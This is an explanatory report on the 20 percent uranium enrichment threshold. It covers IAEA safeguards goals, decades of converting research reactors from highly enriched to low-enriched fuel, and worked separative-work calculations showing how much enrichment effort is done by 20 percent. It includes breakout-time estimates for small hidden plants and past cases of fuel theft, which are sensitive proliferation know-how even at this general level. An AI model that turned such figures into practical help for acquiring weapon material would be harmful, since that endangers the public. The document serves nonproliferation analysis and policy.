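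The one-month and one-year figures still appear in descriptions of the 20 percent line, but they no longer fully describe current practice. They applied to states where the IAEA had not concluded that all nuclear activities were declared, and even in 2001 the agency could accept longer goals for other states. The current edition of the IAEA's glossary (2022) no longer lists the three goals among its safeguards concepts. It now defines detection time as the estimated time available to detect a particular step on a state's possible path to weapon material.

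For most purposes, the IAEA now draws up a separate plan for each state. Its analysts work out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, then decide how often inspectors should check each step. They consider the state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities, the type of safeguards agreement it has, and its record of cooperation. Where there is no plan, the agency relies mainly on its older Safeguards Criteria, which use the conversion times. The significant quantities and conversion times are the same as in 2001, with the same break at 20 percent.

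The newer method is better for judging how far a state is from weapon-usable uranium. Two countries with identical stores of 19.75 percent fuel can now get different inspection schedules if only one could enrich the fuel further. Under the fixed goals, both would have been in the one-year class unless the IAEA had already cleared one of them of undeclared activities.

At an enrichment plant, the line also helps define what inspectors look for. Besides checking that no declared uranium is missing, they need to conclude that the operator hasn't secretly produced direct-use material. The IAEA gives undeclared production of highly enriched uranium as an example of how a state might misuse such a plant. An operator licensed to make 5 percent fuel who secretly made 19 percent uranium would also violate the plant's declarations, but the product would still be in the same class as natural uranium.

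The distinction also applies to some waste. The IAEA can end safeguards on waste if nobody could practicably recover the nuclear material in it. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must still report where it keeps or reprocesses that waste if it is intermediate-level or high-level and contains highly enriched uranium, plutonium or uranium-233. Waste whose only nuclear material is low-enriched uranium is exempt.

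## Converting research reactors from highly enriched fuel

The United States began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU) for research reactors in 1958, and by 1978 it had sent almost 18 tonnes abroad. Since then, governments have been trying to convert these reactors, and similar ones at home, to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. They have converted or closed more than a hundred. The reactors that are hardest to convert still run on weapon-grade uranium, and the US government is helping to pay for a new reactor designed to use it.

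### How weapon-grade fuel spread

In *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2004) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors to about 40 countries. The first ones ran on low-enriched uranium (LEU), but scientists then wanted more intense neutron beams and longer-lasting fuel, and the suppliers loosened their export rules. By the mid-1970s most of the exported reactors ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), usually weapon-grade. American HEU exports continued after 1978 and totaled 26 tonnes by 1992, mostly to Western Europe, Canada and Japan.

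Few research reactors have enough HEU in their cores for a weapon, but their sites can hold more in storage. A busy reactor needs new fuel several times a year, so its operator keeps fresh fuel in store, and used fuel can sit in cooling ponds for decades. Glaser calculated that fuel initially enriched to 93 percent is still HEU, at 81 percent, after the reactor has consumed 40 percent of its uranium-235. Intense radioactivity protects used fuel from thieves at first, but this fades. Von Hippel cites a US Department of Energy count of 128 research reactors and associated facilities with at least 20 kilograms of HEU on site.

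Thieves and governments have both tried to divert this fuel. In 1992 a worker at a fuel factory in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole weapon-grade uranium dozens of times, always in amounts too small for the plant's accounting to detect. He had 1.5 kilograms when investigators caught him during an unrelated case. According to Glaser, Iraq planned in 1991 to seize 80 percent enriched fuel from a Soviet-supplied reactor, while the fuel was under IAEA safeguards, and enrich it further for a weapon.

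### The programmes of 1978

India's nuclear explosion in 1974 drew attention to the risks of these exports. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to provide. In 1978 the Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR), which Argonne National Laboratory manages. Its first task was to develop LEU fuel for the foreign reactors that the United States was supplying with HEU. This was an odd response to India's test, because LEU fuel produces more plutonium than HEU fuel.

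The Soviet Union started its own programme in the same year. It had converted most of its reactors abroad to 36 percent fuel by the time the country collapsed, after which the programme ran out of money. Under the IAEA's classification this was no progress, since 36 percent fuel is still HEU. But the lower enrichment did make the fuel harder to use in a weapon. Interpolating between Glaser's figures gives a bare critical mass of about 270 kilograms at 36 percent, five times the figure for weapon-grade uranium.

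Later programmes also collected the fuel. In 1996 the United States offered to take back some of the used fuel it had supplied. The United States, Russia and the IAEA then set up a joint effort to return Soviet-supplied fuel from 16 countries, and by mid-2004 it had recovered about 95 kilograms of fresh HEU from Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Libya. Inside Russia, the United States paid facilities to give up HEU so that two plants could dilute it to 19 percent. Many facilities were reluctant; according to von Hippel, having HEU on site brought their staff higher salaries, longer holidays and earlier retirement.

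Responsibility for converting reactors passed from RERTR to the Global Threat Reduction Initiative and then to the Office of Material Management and Minimization. The office is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread.

### Why the fuel has to be denser

A fuel element with 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains 930 grams of uranium-235. An operator who replaces it with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent needs 4.7 kilograms of uranium (93 ÷ 19.75) to get the same 930 grams.

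That is still too little to run the reactor as before. The extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so the new fuel needs more uranium-235 to compensate. Other ingredients may absorb neutrons too. Molybdenum, which some of the newest fuels contain, captures ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium. Some operators also raise the reactor's power to restore the strength of their neutron beams, which burns fuel faster. The National Academies estimate that these effects together multiply the amount of LEU needed by 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor. The operator therefore needs between 5.6 and 9.4 kilograms of LEU to replace the kilogram of HEU.

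Existing reactors can rarely take larger fuel elements to hold the extra uranium that low-enriched fuel needs. The fuel usually consists of thin plates with water flowing through narrow gaps between them, and the safety analysis depends on the shape of those gaps. The core can't grow either, because beam tubes and experiments fit closely around it. Designers therefore have to leave the plates much as they are and pack five to ten times as much uranium into them.

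In principle, the fuel plates have room for more uranium. The filling of each plate, called the fuel meat, is traditionally a powdered uranium compound dispersed in aluminium. Von Hippel gives the usual density of HEU fuel as 0.5 to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, compared with almost 19 for solid uranium metal. Pure metal makes bad fuel, though, because fission gases collect inside it and make it swell.

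The uranium density that LEU fuel needs depends on the fuel a reactor already uses. If that fuel has 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre at 93 percent enrichment, LEU fuel needs 4.7 grams to match the uranium-235, or 5.6 with the smallest correction. A reactor that starts at 1.7 grams needs 8 before any correction. This is why some reactors converted in the 1980s, while others, whose designers had used the densest HEU fuel they could get and left no margin, are still waiting.

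### From silicide to uranium-molybdenum

The 1980 international evaluation that endorsed the 20 percent limit included a cautious forecast of how far the uranium density of reactor fuel could rise. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quotes the forecast that manufacturers, who could already supply 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre, might reach 2 after more development and eventually 3. At 3 grams, 90 percent or more of research reactors were expected to be able to convert.

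By about 1990 the American conversion programme had a fuel made from uranium silicide, a compound of uranium and silicon, that held 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. This was dense enough to convert most of the foreign reactors that the United States supplied and most reactors at American universities. By 1995, 20 of the 38 larger foreign reactors that had used American highly enriched uranium were at some stage of conversion.

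Manufacturers could not raise the uranium density of silicide fuel much further, because plates become difficult to make and more likely to fail when uranium-bearing particles fill more than 50 to 55 percent of the meat. A higher density required denser particles or a fuel without aluminium powder.

The American programme lost its funding for this work around 1990 and resumed it in 1996, when researchers turned to an alloy of uranium with 6 to 10 percent molybdenum (U-Mo). The molybdenum keeps the metal in a form that swells much less. Fuel made of alloy particles in aluminium could hold up to 8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and the programme hoped to bring it to market around the end of 2006. Early in 2004, French, Russian and American researchers published tests in which the fuel cracked and swelled after the reactor had consumed 30 to 40 percent of the uranium-235. The problem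 was in a layer that formed where the particles touched the aluminium, while the alloy itself seemed sound.

A "monolithic" plate avoids this problem by replacing the powder with a single foil of the alloy inside the cladding. The foil has no particles for the aluminium to react with, and designers can raise the amount of uranium by making it thicker. American and German engineers are pursuing this design for their reactors that are hardest to convert.

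In 2025 Kyoto University loaded a first-of-its-kind uranium-molybdenum alloy fuel into two cores of its critical assembly, an experimental reactor for physics research and training. A Korean institute made the alloy powder and the French manufacturer Framatome turned it into fuel, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). This is useful progress but probably a mild test, because critical assemblies run at almost no power and will expose the fuel to little of the heat and damage that made the earlier plates fail.

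### Why the target was not lower

Fuel density is one reason to convert reactors from 93 percent enriched uranium to 19.75 percent rather than to 10 percent or lower. To hold as much uranium-235 per cubic centimetre as silicide fuel at 19.75 percent, fuel at 10 percent would need about 9.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and fuel at 5 percent would need 19, the density of solid uranium metal. No qualified fuel came close to either density when the conversion programmes began, or for long afterwards. A larger core could use less enriched fuel, but its neutrons would be more spread out, so experimenters would get weaker beams.

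Plutonium is the other reason, since a reactor makes more of it on less enriched fuel. Below some level of enrichment, further cuts add more danger from plutonium than they remove from uranium. Glaser tried to find that level in 2006.

Glaser modelled a typical 30-megawatt materials-testing reactor running 300 days a year. He simulated how the composition of its fuel changed at enrichments from 5 to 93 percent. Every version had the same density of uranium-235, and he assumed that the operator removed fuel once the reactor had used 40 percent of its uranium-235. He then added up the material someone could obtain from one year's fresh fuel and one year's used fuel, and scored its value to a weapon-maker. Uranium scored lower as enrichment fell, because a weapon-maker would need more of it and because it is a poorer material in other ways.

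The table gives his results for an adversary who can use both uranium and plutonium but can't enrich uranium. The last column rescales his scores so that weapon-grade fuel scores 100.

| Enrichment of fresh fuel | Fresh uranium per year | Plutonium in a year's used fuel | Combined value to a weapon-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 31 kg | 0.08 kg | 100 |
| 70 percent | 40 kg | 0.28 kg | 60 |
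| 45 percent | 62 kg | 0.52 kg | 30 |
| 30 percent | 91 kg | 0.77 kg | 17 |
| 19.75 percent | 136 kg | 1.07 kg | 11 |
| 10 percent | 255 kg | 1.80 kg | 12 |
| 5 percent | 463 kg | 3.02 kg | 19 |

Switching from 93 percent to 19.75 percent enriched fuel increases plutonium production about 13-fold but reduces the combined value by almost 90 percent. Production is still modest. At 1.07 kilograms a year, it would take seven and a half years to accumulate the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. With 5 percent fuel, it would take less than three years.

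The curve is very flat around its minimum, which Glaser puts at 15 to 20 percent enrichment. Fuel at 10 percent scores only slightly worse than fuel at 19.75 percent. Glaser also calls it a coincidence that plutonium production is still fairly low in the range where uranium stops being practical for direct use in a weapon. The officials who chose 20 percent in 1954 had ignored plutonium.

The answer also depends on the adversary. The least capable adversary Glaser considers can use only uranium, so plutonium doesn't count and lower enrichment is always better. For this adversary, on the same kind of scale, with weapon-grade fuel at 100, 45 percent fuel scores 24, 30 percent fuel scores 6, and 19.75 percent fuel scores well under 1. Conversion mainly helps against such adversaries, who might steal fuel but could do little to improve it.

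A third adversary has a small enrichment plant. With very little capacity, the best enrichment is still around 20 percent, but it falls as the plant grows. At the largest capacity in the model, which is tiny by commercial standards, Glaser found that the distinction between LEU and HEU no longer mattered much. He adds that a country with a much bigger plant could start from undeclared natural uranium and would not need to take research-reactor fuel that inspectors monitor.

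Glaser calls the analysis highly simplified, and some of the simplifications matter. Adding uranium and plutonium into one score assumes that the adversary can extract plutonium from highly radioactive used fuel. If extraction is a serious obstacle, plutonium should have less weight, and the best enrichment would then be lower. The model also leaves out the extra uranium-235 that real LEU fuel needs. It covers only normal operation, but an operator who set out to make plutonium in such a reactor could produce several times as much as the LEU fuel does in normal operation.

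Glaser's result is a much more convincing argument against going above 20 percent than against going below it. He intended it as the former, at a time when designers in Germany and France were considering fuel at 30 to 50 percent. In his model, such fuel posed a greater proliferation risk than fuel just under 20 percent for every adversary except some of those with enrichment plants, for whom the results were mixed.

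### Export laws and reluctant operators

Reactor operators don't have to buy LEU fuel just because a suitable one exists. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Schumer amendment, named after Representative Charles Schumer, which used export licences to press foreign operators to switch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could license HEU for a foreign research reactor only if no fuel of lower enrichment would work in it, the recipient promised to switch as soon as one did, and the United States was "actively developing" a replacement. The same conditions applied to targets, the pieces of uranium that operators put into reactors to make medical isotopes.

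That last requirement was sensible because operators could convert only if someone developed a suitable fuel. But the law could put pressure only on customers who needed regular deliveries from the United States. Small reactors can run on one core for their whole lives, so their operators may never need another licence. Operators of large reactors could buy fuel from other countries. Russia set no such conditions, and von Hippel reports that it became an alternative supplier for the last few West European reactors on HEU. In *On the Importance of Ending the Use of HEU* (2002), Glaser and von Hippel warned that new supply agreements could encourage operators to delay conversion.

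Makers of medical isotopes resisted conversion most effectively. Hospitals use technetium-99m to diagnose heart disease and cancer. It comes from molybdenum-99, which can't be stockpiled because its half-life is under three days, so producers could argue that any interruption would harm patients. Von Hippel replied that converting the targets was technically straightforward and that three of the smaller producers were already doing it. In 2003 the Canadian producer Nordion and an American company backed an exemption from the 1992 law, which came close to passing. Congress adopted an exemption in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allowed exports of HEU for medical isotopes to Canada and four European countries on easier terms.

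Scientists who use the reactors worry that conversion will leave them with fewer neutrons. The conversion programmes took this seriously from the start, partly because they needed the operators' cooperation. Under the terms set by the 1980 evaluation, conversion could not reduce safety or reliability, and could only marginally reduce performance or increase cost. These terms made conversion acceptable to most operators. They also gave the operators of the best reactors a good reason to wait for a better fuel, as those operators have now done for decades.

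Lack of money has delayed some of the easier conversions. A 1986 rule required American reactors licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to convert, but only if the government paid. Eleven university reactors did so, for between $400,000 and $1.6 million each. In 2004, suitable fuel was available for another eight American reactors, but there were no funds to buy it. The rule did not cover reactors owned by the Department of Energy, whose laboratories housed the two largest users of HEU on Glaser and von Hippel's 2002 list. Each needed roughly 150 kilograms a year, about four times as much as Germany's FRM-II.

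Von Hippel thought that about a hundred HEU-fuelled reactors were used too little to justify a new core, and that their owners should shut them down instead of converting them.

American laboratories also had a reason to convert besides the risk of theft. Glaser and von Hippel argued that the treaty system was losing legitimacy because countries with weapons kept using HEU in their reactors while denying it to others. By their argument, an American reactor should convert even if nobody could steal its fuel.

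### The count by late 2026

The Kyoto assembly brought to 111 the number of HEU-fuelled research reactors that NNSA had converted or verified as shut down since 1978. At the end of 2003 the American programme had converted 31. Only the later figure includes closures, so the two are not directly comparable. Officially, a reactor counts as converted once its operator has inserted the first LEU fuel assembly, even if the rest of the core is still HEU.

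The reduction in HEU abroad is harder to measure. In January 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 17.5 tonnes of American HEU remained in 51 countries. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that states without nuclear weapons now hold about 4 tonnes of HEU from all sources, excluding fuel that has been in a reactor. Part of the difference arises because the earlier figure included used fuel and HEU in nuclear-armed France, but fewer countries now have fresh HEU that could be stolen.

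The programmes have also changed the kinds of research reactors countries build. Glaser and von Hippel found that only Libya, Russia, China and Germany had started building HEU-fuelled research reactors since 1980. The United States cancelled one at the planning stage in 1995.

Most of the reactors still to be converted are powerful ones. In 2016 the National Academies listed 26 for which no existing LEU fuel was suitable: seven in the United States, five in Western Europe, and 14 that were in Russia or of Russian design. In 2004 von Hippel had hoped that almost all research reactors above 1 megawatt could be converted by about 2012 if the very dense fuels succeeded, but those fuels are still being tested.

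Germany's FRM-II, near Munich, is the most awkward case because its designers chose HEU long after the conversion programme had begun. They used the dense silicide fuel that the programme had developed to replace HEU, but made it with weapon-grade uranium. When the reactor started up in 2004, the plan was to reduce the enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010, but this did not happen. In November 2026 the reactor was still running on HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). Framatome had just made the first two full-size plates of monolithic uranium-molybdenum for it, using depleted uranium as a stand-in. Enriched plates are due to be tested in a reactor in 2028.

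Converting the American reactors depends on the same kind of fuel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the fuel should make it possible to convert six reactors, including the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge and the reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers were still presenting designs and test plans for the fuel elements at an American Nuclear Society meeting in 2025.

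Belgium's BR2 is closer to conversion. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026), it runs on American uranium enriched to 93 percent, and the United States approved another export as recently as May 2023. Its operator has asked the Belgian regulator for permission to switch to LEU and hopes for approval in 2027. The conversion was difficult because the operator rearranges the core between its seven cycles a year to suit different users, so engineers had to show that LEU fuel would be safe in many layouts. The Argonne team has spent a decade on the conversion. BR2 also makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, according to Hale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). If the conversion goes well, others will find it harder to argue that a major isotope producer needs HEU fuel.

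Converted reactors need a steady supply of uranium at 19.75 percent, and the United States has mostly made it by diluting HEU left over from the weapons programme. In 2015 an official expected the main stock for this purpose to run out around 2025, or around 2033 if a reserve was also used. Developers of new power reactors now want the same kind of material, so research reactors may have to compete for fuel with a much larger customer. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes the dilution of surplus HEU for industry and a shipment of 1.7 tonnes of high-assay LEU from a closed Japanese research facility, which will supply American reactor developers.

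The conversion effort never included most HEU-fuelled propulsion. In 2002, naval reactors were using up to 4 tonnes of HEU a year, while all research reactors together used about 1 tonne.

### A new reactor on weapon-grade fuel

The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, at Idaho National Laboratory, is a test of a reactor with uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt. It relies on fast neutrons, so it needs a great deal of fissile material for its size. It is planned to run for six months at only 200 kilowatts. *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (Physics Today, 2023) reports that it needs more than 600 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. That is over 11 bare critical masses, and about 75 times the amount in the core of FRM-II, a reactor with a hundred times the power.

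In May 2023, former officials and independent experts asked the US government to suspend its HEU test reactor project until the reactor had an LEU design. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US government urged to stop the HEU test reactor project* (2023) quotes their warning that the experiment would undermine a long-standing policy of reducing the use of HEU. They accepted that a redesign would take time and raise some costs, but expected it to save money on security.

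The Energy Department replied that it needed HEU to keep the experiment small. With uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, the core would have to be about three times as tall and three times as wide, and hold 40 times the volume of fuel salt, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US urged not to use bomb-grade uranium in nuclear power experiment*. TerraPower, a company then working on the project, added that the site already handled bomb-grade uranium securely and that its commercial reactor would use fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent.

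A reactor does have to be larger to run without HEU, and theft from a guarded government laboratory is not the most likely route to a weapon. But the reply does little to answer the experts' main concern, which was about precedent. Operators elsewhere have accepted years of work and some loss of performance because the United States told them that civilian reactors should not run on HEU. Any of them could say that HEU would make a reactor smaller and cheaper, since that is why they originally chose it.

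The project has gone ahead. Idaho National Laboratory began full-scale production of the fuel salt in 2025 (Spangler, *Idaho lab produces first-ever fuel for fast molten salt reactor experiment*, 2025). In October 2026 the Energy Department approved more funding, aiming for a first chain reaction in 2027 (World Nuclear News, *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development*, 2026). The fuel is presumably still HEU, since switching to LEU would have meant designing a far larger reactor.

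## Why most of the enrichment work is done before 20 percent

A plant that has enriched uranium to just under 20 percent for reactor fuel has already done about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed to make weapon-grade uranium. Commentators on Iran's programme often quote this figure, usually without showing how it is calculated. The calculation requires two short formulas and an assumption about how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

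### Feed, product and tails

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and divides it into two streams. The product has a higher share of uranium-235, and the tails are the depleted remainder. No uranium disappears on the way, so the product and tails together weigh as much as the feed and contain the same amount of uranium-235. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, combines these two conditions into a formula for the feed needed per kilogram of product. In slightly different notation, it is:

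feed ÷ product = (xp − xt) ÷ (xf − xt)

Here xp, xf and xt are the enrichments of the product, feed and tails, written as fractions.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3 percent, which Holdren calls a typical choice, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes (0.93 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 226 kilograms of natural uranium. That feed contains 1.6 kilograms of uranium-235, of which about 0.67 kilograms ends up in the tails.

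An operator could recover more uranium-235 by stripping the tails further, but this takes more work. When natural uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive, it makes sense to leave more uranium-235 in the tails.

### What a separative work unit measures

The standard measure of a plant's effort is separative work, which depends on how thoroughly the plant sorts the two isotopes and how much uranium it sorts. The calculation starts with a "value function", where ln is the natural logarithm:

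V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises without limit as uranium approaches either pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. It therefore measures how well sorted a kilogram of uranium is, in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in, with each stream multiplied by its mass:

separative work = product × V(xp) + tails × V(xt) − feed × V(xf)

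Separative work is measured in kilograms, although it isn't the weight of anything, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). The measure is useful because, according to MIT, the energy and capital a plant needs are both proportional to it for many enrichment technologies. Modern commercial centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to Holdren, and a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment a year.

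For the kilogram at 93 percent, V is 2.22 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the natural uranium. The sum is:

(1 × 2.22) + (224.5 × 5.771) − (225.5 × 4.869) ≈ 200 SWU

The product term accounts for only about 2 of the 200 separative work units. Almost all the rest comes from reducing the uranium-235 content of about 225 kilograms of natural uranium from 0.711 percent to 0.3 percent. The total is large mainly because the plant has to process so much uranium.

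### Stopping on the way to 93 percent

If the operator stops at 20 percent, each kilogram takes 38.3 SWU by the same formulas. A plant later needs 4.7 of those kilograms to make one at 93 percent. Producing the 4.7 kilograms took 180 SWU, and enriching them to 93 percent takes another 20, so the plant had done 90 percent of the work when it reached 20 percent.

The table follows the uranium that will become one kilogram at 93 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent throughout.

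| Enrichment reached | Uranium left | Separative work so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 226 kg | 0 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 19.7 kg | 142 SWU | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.7 kg | 180 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.6 kg | 195 SWU | 97 percent |
| 93 percent | 1 kg | 200 SWU | 100 percent |

Stopping at an intermediate enrichment doesn't change the total separative work, as long as the tails assay stays the same. Holdren shows this with a commercial online calculator, rounding natural uranium to 0.7 percent. Making a kilogram at 93 percent directly from natural uranium takes 202 SWU. Making 19.7 kilograms at 5 percent first takes 143.6 SWU, and enriching that to 93 percent takes another 58.0, for nearly the same total. His figures also put the share of the work done at 71 percent by 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent by 60 percent enrichment. He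 gives no share for 20 percent enrichment, but his inputs produce 90 percent there too.

Nothing special happens to the work at 20 percent. The share is 89.7 percent at 19 percent enrichment and 90.6 percent at 21.

### Why the early steps take the most work

Jeffrey Lewis's *Iran to Enrich 20 Percent LEU* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) describes an illustration that the physicist Francesco Calogero used with students. It starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 7 in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20 percent. Removing just 27 more leaves 7 in 8, or nearly 90 percent.

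Removing the first 860 uranium-238 atoms raises the enrichment by about 4 percentage points, while removing the last 27 raises it by almost 68. Most of the unwanted uranium-238 has already gone by 20 percent, so going from 20 to 90 percent is easier than it looks to someone who reads the enrichment scale as a measure of progress.

Counting atoms slightly exaggerates the pattern. In Calogero's example, the plant has removed 87 percent of the atoms it will ever remove by 5 percent enrichment, and 97 percent by 20 percent enrichment. The corresponding shares of separative work are 71 and 90 percent. They are lower because it takes more work to produce a kilogram of tails from richer feed. Most of the work still comes early because the quantity of tails falls much faster than the work per kilogram rises. Between natural uranium and 5 percent, the plant in the worked example discards 206 kilograms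 of tails at about 0.7 SWU per kilogram. Between 60 and 93 percent, it discards only about half a kilogram, at nearly 10 SWU per kilogram.

### Close by one measure, far by the other

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapon-grade. The remaining tenth reduces the bare critical mass nearly 15-fold. Most of the work happens at enrichments too low for any quantity of bare metal to sustain a chain reaction. A plant that produces only ordinary power-reactor fuel can do about 70 percent of the enrichment work for a weapon.

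Critical mass matters more than the remaining enrichment work when a thief holds the uranium, but the reverse is true for a state with centrifuges. Such a state could enrich the 782 kilograms needed for one critical sphere at 19.75 percent into about 164 kilograms at 93 percent, enough for three critical spheres.

The work curve would be a poor basis for a single line that applies to everyone. Half the work is done by about 2.2 percent enrichment, which is below the level of the fuel in nearly all commercial power reactors. A line there would put almost the whole civil nuclear industry on the dangerous side, while a line where 90 percent of the work is done would not cover stocks enriched to 5 percent.

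### How the choice of tails changes the figure

The share of enrichment work done by 20 percent hardly changes across the usual commercial range of tails, which Holdren gives as 0.2 to 0.4 percent. With tails at 0.2 percent, producing a kilogram of uranium at 93 percent takes about 236 SWU, and 91 percent of that work is done by the time enrichment reaches 20 percent. With tails at 0.4 percent, the total falls to about 177 SWU and the share to 89 percent.

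The share changes more if the plant uses richer tails in the later steps. A state that is in a hurry and has plenty of partly enriched uranium would have little reason to strip its tails as thoroughly as a commercial company does. In *HALEU*, John Carlson (2024) calculated the work needed for one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, which is 27.8 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. He assumed tails of 0.3 percent when the feed is natural uranium and 2 percent when it is already enriched.

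| Feed | Amount of feed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | 5,370 SWU |
| 5 percent | 815 kg | 835 SWU |
| 19.75 percent | 138 kg | 345 SWU |

By this calculation, the remaining work is about 16 percent of the natural-uranium total for fuel at 5 percent, and just over 6 percent for fuel at 19.75 percent. With tails at 0.3 percent, it would be about 29 and 10 percent. The richer tails in Carlson's calculation save work but use more uranium. At 5 percent, the holder needs 815 kilograms of feed instead of about 530. Making those 815 kilograms would have taken about 5,870 SWU, more than the entire economical route from natural uranium, so Carlson's 16 percent measures the work remaining, not the work already put into the stock.

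Different tails also explain why experts disagree slightly about how much of the enrichment work is already done when uranium reaches 60 percent. The physicist Robert Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts it at 99 percent, compared with Holdren's 97. Goldston assumes a target of 90 percent enrichment rather than 93, and his totals are consistent with tails of about 20 percent. A plant run this way would discard uranium at the bottom of the HEU range to save a few hundred SWU. Both figures are right for their assumptions, and the difference hardly matters for policy.

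The difference is larger at the low end. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* gives the share as 70 percent at an enrichment of 3.5 percent. The share would be 63 percent if tails stayed at 0.3 percent throughout, and about 72 percent if the later steps left tails as rich as natural uranium. The published figure is therefore plausible, but it depends on an unstated assumption.

### Ninety percent of the work on how much uranium?

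The percentage applies to each kilogram, regardless of how much uranium there is. If an old research reactor has 30 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent, 90 percent of the work needed to enrich that uranium to weapon grade has already been done. But the whole stock took only about 1,130 SWU to produce, roughly a fifth of what a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes. Further enrichment would yield about 6.5 kilograms at 90 percent, and the operator would have to start again with more feed to make the rest of a significant quantity.

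A stock can also be large enough to produce a significant quantity of HEU while still counting as less than a significant quantity of LEU. The LEU threshold is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or 380 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent. On Carlson's figures, 138 kilograms of that uranium would be enough feed for one significant quantity of HEU, so 380 kilograms could produce almost three, before any losses.

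The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) presumes that the 75-kilogram figure represents the feed an enrichment plant would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, with an allowance for losses. If so, the figure suits natural uranium better than fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. Carlson's 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium contain 43 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 27 in his 138 kilograms of HALEU. The plant discards much less uranium-235 when its feed is already close to 20 percent, but the IAEA's figure stays the same.

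### From work to time

How long the remaining 10 percent of the work takes depends on the plant's capacity. According to the National Academies, reaching 90 percent takes about 1,750 SWU from 4.5 percent feed and about 550 SWU from 19.75 percent feed, with tails of 0.25 percent in both cases. (The text gives these figures for a single kilogram, but they match the 27.8 kilograms in a significant quantity.)

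A plant that could supply one large power reactor would do 1,750 SWU in between four and five days and 550 SWU in less than two, ignoring the time needed to reconfigure it. A hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take about four months to do 1,750 SWU and about 40 days to do 550. Starting from HALEU therefore saves only a few days at the large plant but almost three months at the small one. The small plant's operator could instead start from HALEU, still take about four months, and build a plant a third of the size, which would presumably be easier to hide.

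The experts who spoke to the National Academies disagreed about how much this matters. One from the IAEA said that HALEU would not give states "an extra edge", because access to a few diverted containers might cut the time from perhaps two months to one. But a month can matter if inspectors visit only every few weeks. The nuclear engineer Shikha Prasad (2024), in *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?*, similarly calls the work remaining from either 5 or 20 percent very small compared with the work of enriching natural uranium to 5 percent. That is a fair description with Carlson's richer tails, but it is less convincing with tails at 0.3 percent, when going from 5 to 93 percent takes 58 SWU per kilogram of product, about two-fifths of the 142 needed to reach 5 percent.

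Technology has also made the remaining separative work less of an obstacle than it was in 1979, although the percentages of work are the same. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its security rule that year, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and requires enormous facilities. The agency's stated concern about uranium below 20 percent was that someone might divert it to another country for further enrichment or for making plutonium. Centrifuge plants have since become much more compact and efficient. The National Academies doubt that starting above 10 percent still gives a country with modern centrifuges a major advantage over starting below it.

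The price of enrichment is also not proportional to the work, because security rules and a thin market affect it. In estimating the cost of commercial HALEU, Carlson assumes $175 per SWU for enrichment up to 5 percent and $1,000 per SWU from there to 19.75 percent. For each kilogram of HALEU, a fuel buyer would pay about $5,500 for the first 32 SWU or so and $8,000 for the last 8. The higher price above 5 percent is unlikely to deter a government that already owns the centrifuges.

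### What separative work leaves out

Enrichment plants produce enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which must be converted to metal before it can be used in a weapon. The IAEA puts this conversion at one to three weeks, assuming that the state has already built the weapon's other parts and not counting the time to transport the uranium and assemble the weapon. Holdren reports estimates of a month to a year for Iran to make weapons once it has the material. If enrichment takes only days, these later steps could easily account for most of the time.

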